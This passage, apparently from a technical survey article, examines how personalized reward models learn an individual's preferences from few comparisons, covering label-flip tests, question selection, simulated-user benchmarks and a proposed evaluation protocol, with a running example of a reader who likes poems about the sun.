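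As with PerSPL, a few shared scores were enough. MRM improved slightly when Cai and colleagues used two instead of one, but adding more made little difference. Either people's preferences in these datasets differ mainly in one way, or six conversations are too few to reveal the other differences.

For the worst-served tenth of new users on PRISM, MRM's accuracy was about 38%, which is below chance. The test sets are so small that bad luck could produce this figure, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned those users' tastes backwards. For example, if MRM were right 65% of the time for every user, and each user had ten test comparisons, the tenth of users with the lowest scores would still average about 37%.

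### What unlabeled text can add

Unlike LoRe, PerSPL also trains on its own guesses about which unlabeled texts each user would like. Comparisons alone aren't enough to make these guesses. Suppose a model scores the preferred and rejected replies to one prompt 101 and 100, and those to another prompt 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no cutoff separates the likes from the dislikes, because one rejected reply scores 100 and one preferred reply scores 1.

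Xu and colleagues fix this with score centering. During training, they add a penalty for each labeled pair,

((r⁺ + r⁻) / 2)²

where r⁺ is the score of the preferred text and r⁻ is the score of the rejected one. The penalty is smallest when the two scores average zero. In the example, both pairs would have scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and a cutoff of zero would work for all four replies.

PerSPL then uses each user's labels to convert scores into probabilities that the user would like a text, so it can't start without any labels. With a threshold of 80%, it marks texts above 80% as liked and those below 20% as disliked, and ignores the rest. It retrains on the real labels and these guesses, makes new guesses, and repeats.

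In one controlled test on PersonalLLM, Xu and colleagues reversed a fifth of the labels to make the task harder. Adding unlabeled texts raised average accuracy by 3.2 points when the same chatbots had written the labeled and unlabeled texts, but by 0.7 points when two other chatbots had written the whole pool. For new users alone, accuracy rose by 2.2 points in the first case and fell by 0.2 points in the second.

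On HelpSteer2 and Reddit TLDR, the unlabeled texts raised accuracy for new users by 0 to 0.6 points, so most of PerSPL's lead over LoRe for these users must come from something else. Without score centering, the same texts lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 7.1 points.

A pool of unlabeled texts can help because once a few labels identify a pattern, the model can find it in many other texts. But if the labels leave it unclear whether a poetry reader likes sun or warmth, a thousand unlabeled poems won't make it clear.

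*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) takes a similar approach with more labels. It uses a few hundred labeled examples to train a simple classifier on a language model's activations. The classifier then labels a large collection of texts, which are used to train the language model. According to the paper, this reduces the number of human labels by a factor of 100, though language models did nearly all the judging.

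The same paper found that texts people would like and dislike form separate clusters in a model's activations, but that training the model to be an assistant erases the clusters for less standard preferences. If that applies to tastes as odd as the sun rule, they may be easier to find in a base model. But a few hundred labels is a lot to ask of one reader, and the paper mainly uses the method where labels are scarce, which isn't quite the same as learning one person's taste.

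### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

If a person will make only ten comparisons, a system should choose them carefully. Asking about the pairs where the model is least certain can waste some of them, because the answers may reveal nothing about the person's preferences. Suppose a reader's rule depends on whether a poem mentions the sun. If neither poem in a pair does, the model is right to give each a 50% probability, but her answer won't reveal anything about the rule.

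Expected information gain avoids this problem. It is the mutual information between the person's taste z and the answer v to a question, or how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the taste:

I(v; z) = H(z) − E[H(z | v)]

where H measures uncertainty in bits and E is the average over the possible answers.

Suppose half of the remaining rules predict poem A with 90% probability, and the other half predict poem B with 90% probability. The model gives each poem a 50% chance overall, as it does for the pair without the sun. But here the expected gain is 0.53 bits instead of zero, because her answer will make one half of the rules less likely.

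Bose and colleagues used this measure in a system called CAPE, or a simpler measure of uncertainty where that worked better. CAPE asks people about features of an answer, such as humor or formal definitions, instead of showing them two texts. It has already learned from other users how these preferences go together. For example, it may next ask about formal definitions if someone strongly dislikes a conversational tone, or about humor if they like that tone.

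In tests of CAPE, each task had 15 possible features, and a typical simulated user cared about two to four of them. The researchers scored the final answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Answers based on the average user's preferences, without asking the user anything, scored between 72 and 82. CAPE's answers scored between 77 and 87 after five questions.

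Choosing the questions adaptively helped only modestly, as five chosen questions worked about as well as six random ones. Knowing how preferences go together mattered much more. Without that knowledge, the scores stayed close to those for the average user, however many questions the system asked.

Choosing questions helped only a little, partly because the system started with a short list of relevant features, so even a random question was fairly likely to be useful. With the rare words in the earlier toy calculation, 19 out of 20 random pairs revealed nothing about the reader's rule, so choosing pairs well would save far more work. But if a system doesn't consider it possible that a reader's taste involves the sun, the calculation used to choose questions gives it no reason to ask about the sun.

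Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, tested a similar idea on real people. They had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of AI-designed app screens. On average, two participants agreed on 62% of the pairs. A new user then makes eight comparisons, which the system chooses one at a time and which take two to three minutes altogether. The system gives more weight to earlier participants whose choices resemble the new user's. To predict the new user's choice between two new screens, it finds similar-looking pairs that the earlier participants judged and combines their choices using those weights.

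Twelve new users preferred the screens chosen this way to those from every other method, including one that followed the users' own written descriptions of what they liked. People may find it easier to recognize a good layout than to describe one. The sample was small, though, and picking from several candidate designs may also have helped. The system also cannot represent a taste that none of the 20 original participants had.

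*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) also accounts for the effort of answering questions. Suppose answering a question is as much trouble for the poetry reader as getting three slightly worse recommendations. A system that considers only the next recommendation will never ask it, but the question is worthwhile if she'll use the system a hundred times. The paper proves that a system which values only the current task never learns such a preference, and describes a method that estimates how often the answer will be useful later. A question about the sun could easily be one of these, since most pairs of poems don't test that preference.

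### Do simulated users make few labels look sufficient?

PerSPL's largest gain over Skywork was on PersonalLLM, where the users are simulated, and there is reason to think these users are unusually easy to learn about.

Each simulated user in PersonalLLM is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, and most of the weight tends to fall on one or two of them. If a user followed just one of the ten, identifying it would take 3.3 bits, so four well-chosen comparisons could be enough, and PerSPL had nine. PerSPL also works from the internal representations of Skywork, another reward model, which probably already capture much of what the simulated preferences are made from.

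The simulation also leaves out opposite tastes. The weights in PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2 are never negative, so simulated users may differ in how much they value verbosity, but none prefers a less verbose reply for its own sake. Real people do have opposite tastes. When Peng, Bigham and Wu asked participants to explain their choices on the most divisive pairs of screens, some preferred light themes and others dark, and some wanted more images and others fewer. A model that makes the same predictions for everyone will do better with simulated users who all value the same things, which may be why Skywork reached 82% on PersonalLLM without any labels.

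A model may need little information about a person when it already knows the relevant features. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two texts better matches an author's style, given one sample of the author's writing. It was right about 94% of the time on new authors, and two more samples added less than a percentage point. A general chat model, Llama 3.1 70B, did about as well without special training. The test set covered only five authors, and many of the wrong options were texts by somebody else or only loosely related to the topic. A page of someone's writing also contains far more information than one comparison, so this isn't evidence that one label is enough to learn someone's taste.

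Real people contradict themselves, which limits any model's accuracy, so the smaller gains with real people don't prove that simulated users are too easy. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users don't have noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences. Real users might therefore need more labels than simulated ones even if their tastes were just as simple.

Results are less encouraging on pairs where the choice depends mainly on personal preference. Ma and colleagues tested four personalized reward models on their benchmark and got accuracies between 49% and 68%, depending on the model and subject. The best general model, which had no information about the user, did better. But the benchmark has only one question from each user, so the personalized models had little chance to learn anyone's taste from previous choices.

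A better simulation could give every user a private rule like the poetry reader's, with likes and dislikes equally common, and test on rules that no training user had followed. A system with two shared scores would probably stay close to 50% for most of these users, even with hundreds of labels each. A system that considered every word separately could learn the rules, but it would need to show people pairs that differed on the right words.

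## Why can a model be given the labels and still miss the preference?

A label helps only if it changes what the model predicts. Suppose the poetry reader marks four comparisons, and a system puts them in the prompt of a personalized reward model. We can check whether the model uses her choices by swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels. The poems stay the same, but the examples now describe a reader with the opposite taste, so the predictions should change.

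Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran this test with simulated users in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026). On average, 85.95% of the initially correct predictions stayed the same after the swap.

### Swapping preferred and rejected

In UF-P-2, one of the researchers' datasets, some users always prefer the more helpful chatbot reply and the rest prefer the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds users who care about following instructions or about truthfulness, and the third dataset is PersonalLLM. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, to predict a user's choices from prompts that each contained four of that user's comparisons.

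They sometimes swapped only some of the pairs. They kept an altered prompt only if some user in the dataset could have made those choices and every such user would prefer the other reply in the test pair. The labels therefore determined the right answer both before and after the swap, and a model that used them correctly would have changed its answer every time. The share of answers that changed, or flip rate, was 14.05%. Tossing a coin for each answer would have produced about 50%.

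The low flip rate and the models' low accuracy are probably the same failure measured in two ways. Suppose the labels lead a model to the right answer on a share *f* of pairs, and on the rest it gives the same answer whatever the labels are and is right half the time. Its accuracy is then (1 + f) / 2, and its flip rate is 2f / (1 + f). Qwen's flip rate on UF-P-2 was 6.83%, which would mean the labels mattered in 3.5% of pairs and accuracy was about 52%. The measured accuracy was 53%.

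Telling Qwen to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. Adding a paragraph of instructions on how to read them raised the flip rate to 8.98% on UF-P-2 but lowered it from 20.82% to 8.17% on UF-P-4.

An earlier paper, *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, found that off-the-shelf models struggled to infer preferences from feedback in the prompt, and that fine-tuning was "almost necessary". Wang and colleagues' models mostly failed even after fine-tuning. Model size may explain some of the difference, since the models that improved in the earlier paper had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

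### Using the examples without using the choices

The examples did affect the models' output. On UF-P-2, including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% for Qwen and from 50% to almost 100% for Llama. Accuracy on new prompts was only 53% for Qwen and 52% for Llama.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on cues that are easier to use than the choices, such as which questions the user had asked before. They drew the four comparisons for each training item from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations, so the combination could identify the item. A model could then, for example, memorize which reply wins when those four questions appear, without connecting any label to a reply. They didn't test this explanation.

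Topics can also improve predictions on new items, which makes a system look more personal than it is. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that sorts news articles into categories, using six earlier articles from the user's profile. Replacing those articles with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. When the model was given only the categories of the earlier articles, the same swap still lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. Swapping in the history of a user with similar articles lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

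Knowing someone's usual topics helps with sorting news, but it helps much less with predicting a poetry reader's preferences, because a reader who loves poems about the sun and one who hates them could have compared exactly the same poems.

### Familiar tasks and new rules

A model can be shown which poems a reader chose and still miss her preference, partly because "Which poem is better?" is a familiar task. If the examples only help the model recognize that task, it applies the standard of quality it already had, regardless of her choices. To learn her preference, it has to use the connection between each choice and the poems she was choosing between.

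Training a model on prompts with examples doesn't guarantee that it will learn to use the pairing between inputs and labels. The random-label experiments in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* included MetaICL, a model with extra training in using examples. Random labels lowered its performance by less than one point, a particularly small drop. The researchers concluded that this training had encouraged the model to ignore the pairing and rely on simpler features, such as the format.

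Flipped labels, unlike random ones, contain a rule that a model can learn. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested prompts in which, for example, every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored against the original labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the flipped ones. Small models hardly changed their answers.

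The same study replaced the labels with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", and larger models again performed better. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* reached a similar conclusion using numbers, letters and symbols as labels. Accuracy with these labels rose with model size and the number of examples, but accuracy with random labels stayed about the same. So larger models were better at learning new rules, but not much better at recognizing familiar tasks.

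In the 2023 experiments, instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written requests, made models better at learning arbitrary labels but less likely to follow flipped ones. That could matter for the poetry reader, because the model already associates "better" with general quality. Labels such as "foo" and "bar" might reduce that association's influence, though the model would still have to learn what they stood for.

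### What newer models do

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how several recent open-weight models learn arbitrary labels for sentences. Attention heads in the middle layers store the class of each example sentence alongside its label, such as "unpleasant evening" alongside "bar". When a new sentence arrives, heads in later layers find stored classes that match it and copy their labels. If comparisons work in a similar way, the sun would have to be among the features the model stores with each choice. A model that stored only how well written each poem was could look up her choices perfectly and still not find her rule.

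They also measured how strongly the examples and the ordinary meanings of the label words affect the answer. The two effects add together when the labels are normal and work against each other when the labels are flipped. The figures below are differences in log probability for Qwen3 base models.

| Parameters | Effect of the examples | Effect of word meanings | Net effect with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
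| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

A net effect of 1.05 means the answer implied by the examples is almost three times as likely as the other. At the smallest size, the two effects cancel. Instruction tuning made both effects about 2.5 times larger in the 4-billion-parameter model, so the model still followed flipped labels only weakly.

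Results for other small models vary. In Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B was given eight movie reviews with flipped labels and followed those labels in only about half of its answers. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it covers, including some with just over a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on one group of tasks. The number of examples also matters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed many more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona.

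Stronger models have trouble with related tasks. In *APeB* (2026), a benchmark based on shopping histories, GPT-5.2 and other large models gained little from a user's history, while a specialized recommendation model gained a lot. The large models still did better with a user's own history than with a shuffled or altered one, so they were using some of the information. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests whether models can infer the rules of text games from demonstrations. Humans beat the strongest model by 13% on a measure of efficient success and by 30% on stating the rules. Neither benchmark reverses a reader's choices, and later models may do better.

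In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025), putting examples in the prompt beat every method guided by a reward model at writing as a particular user would, for language models with at least 3 billion parameters. This seems to suggest that examples are enough, but a sample of someone's writing shows their style even without a label. When a reader compares two poems, the poems don't depend on her taste, so only the label shows which one she likes.

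### Writing the choices into the weights

Fine-tuning is one way to get a model to use the labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that when a task's "yes" and "no" answers were swapped, prompting alone did very badly and fine-tuning on the examples did much better. But fine-tuning a whole model for each person is slow.

The remedy proposed by Wang and colleagues, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), changes only a small set of weights for each user. The model represents every reply as a list of numbers, *k*. For each comparison, P-TTT subtracts the rejected reply's numbers from the preferred reply's and writes the difference into the weights. In a simplified form, the score of a new reply then changes by

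c · Σᵢ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻) · k

where c is a positive constant, and kᵢ⁺ and kᵢ⁻ represent the preferred and rejected replies in comparison i. Replies that resemble the preferred ones gain points, and replies that resemble the rejected ones lose them. Swapping the labels reverses every difference, so the change in score keeps its size but switches sign.

A model can use a reader's choices and still make the same prediction when those choices are reversed. Suppose the model would favor poem A by 2 points without any labels, and the reader's choices add 1.2 points to that lead. Reversing the choices would subtract 1.2 points instead, leaving A ahead by 0.8. P-TTT's average flip rate was 77.81%, compared with 14.05% for putting the examples in the prompt.

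Accuracy also improved. These are the results for Qwen:

| | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

P-TTT's largest gain over the best competing method was 5.85 points, on UF-P-2, where it beat MRM, the method described earlier that learns a good starting point. The gain averaged 3.94 points across both models and all three datasets. When the researchers replaced P-TTT's update with one designed for predicting text, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1%. So the update has to use which response the person preferred, not just change the weights.

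All the users were simulated, and both models were very small by current standards. UF-P-2 has only two kinds of user, so one bit of information is enough to tell them apart, but P-TTT still got a quarter of the pairs wrong.

### When two rules fit the same labels

A model can also use every label correctly and still learn the wrong rule. Suppose the reader compares four pairs of poems and each time chooses a cheerful poem that mentions the sun over a gloomy one that doesn't. Her choices fit "likes poems that mention the sun" and "likes cheerful poems" equally well. Reversing the labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that had learned "likes cheerful poems" would switch to "dislikes cheerful poems" and pass the test.

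More comparisons of the same kind don't help. Suppose an ideal reasoner starts out thinking the cheerful rule is nine times as likely as the sun rule. Both rules predict each of these choices equally well, so the odds stay nine to one however many labels it sees. Testing the model on similar pairs won't expose the error either, because both rules predict all of them correctly.

Asking the reader to choose between a gloomy sun poem and a cheerful harbor poem helps distinguish the two rules. If the reader makes mistakes 10% of the time, each choice of the gloomy sun poem multiplies the odds in favor of the sun rule by nine. The first such choice raises the sun rule's probability from 10% to 50%, and the second raises it to 90%.

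The simplified P-TTT formula shows how a prominent feature can make this harder. In a toy calculation with c = 1, a poem gets 1 for mentioning the sun and 1 for being cheerful. Each of the four preferred poems is (1, 1) and each rejected poem is (0, 0), so the differences add up to (4, 4). A gloomy sun poem, (1, 0), and a cheerful harbor poem, (0, 1), then both gain 4 points. If the reader chooses the gloomy sun poem over the cheerful harbor poem, the total becomes (5, 3), so the sun poem gains 5 points and the harbor poem gains 3.

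Now suppose the model represents cheerfulness twice as strongly, with a 2 instead of a 1. The same four labels give the cheerful harbor poem 16 points and the gloomy sun poem 4. Putting the sun poem ahead now takes three separating choices, and would take 13 after 20 labels that fit both rules. Unlike the ideal reasoner, this method favors the prominent feature more strongly after every ambiguous label. The real P-TTT also trains the rest of the model, which might reduce the effect.

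*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the task was to pick the odd one out from five foods. In one training set, four of the foods came from a single category, such as fruit, and the fifth came from another, so "pick the odd one out" and "pick the one that isn't a fruit" both fit every label. When the researchers tested the reward model on other categories, it often did no better than random guessing (20% with five options). They think it had probably learned the rule about fruit.

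A method that also trained on unlabeled examples from the new category learned the intended rule. This may have worked because "not a fruit" doesn't single out one food when most of the options are vegetables. Unlabeled poems wouldn't help the reader in the same way, since both of her possible rules favor one poem over the other in many new pairs.

Answers of "no preference" can also help distinguish between rules. If neither of two poems mentions the sun, and the reader likes the cheerful one and the gloomy one equally, that counts against the cheerful rule. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses such ties to make models rely less on features that predict people's choices without reflecting quality, and selects the most useful ties from a fixed pool.

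### A short test protocol

A system that claims to learn private preferences from labels should pass a test like this one:

1. Invent readers whose rules are known, with likes and dislikes equally common. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, use a similar design, in which a random, hidden mapping links users' traits to their tastes. They prove that an unpersonalized model then has an expected win rate of exactly 50%.
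2. Put the preferred text first in half of the examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples with the same label. When the right answer was the other label, they were correct at most 12% of the time.
3. Reverse the labels, leave the texts unchanged, and count how many of the correct predictions flip.
4. Hold out comparisons on which rival rules disagree, and report accuracy on them separately.
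5. Compare the results with an unpersonalized model that had its own training, using readers who weren't in the training data.

The table shows what different systems would score in an ideal version of the test. Each reader either likes or dislikes poems that mention the sun, and every labeled poem that mentions the sun is also cheerful.

| What the system does | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on separating pairs | Flip rate on similar pairs |
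|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the labels | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random each time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Learns the cheerful rule | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Learns the sun rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unpersonalized model needs its own training because a model trained to expect a history may do badly without one. In the news experiment by Romanova and colleagues, a user's history appeared to add 4.8 points when they compared the trained model with and without it, but only 2.3 points when they compared against a model trained without any histories. Testing on new people also matters. A user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for people in the training data but by only 0.65 points for new people, and that 0.65-point difference could easily be chance.

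With a real reader, the reversal test requires no extra labels, because it only checks whether the system's predictions change. The result is harder to interpret, though, because her reversed choices might describe someone who prefers clumsy poems, and a model could reasonably assign such a reader a low probability. The separating comparisons require her help, and someone has to think of the rival rules first.
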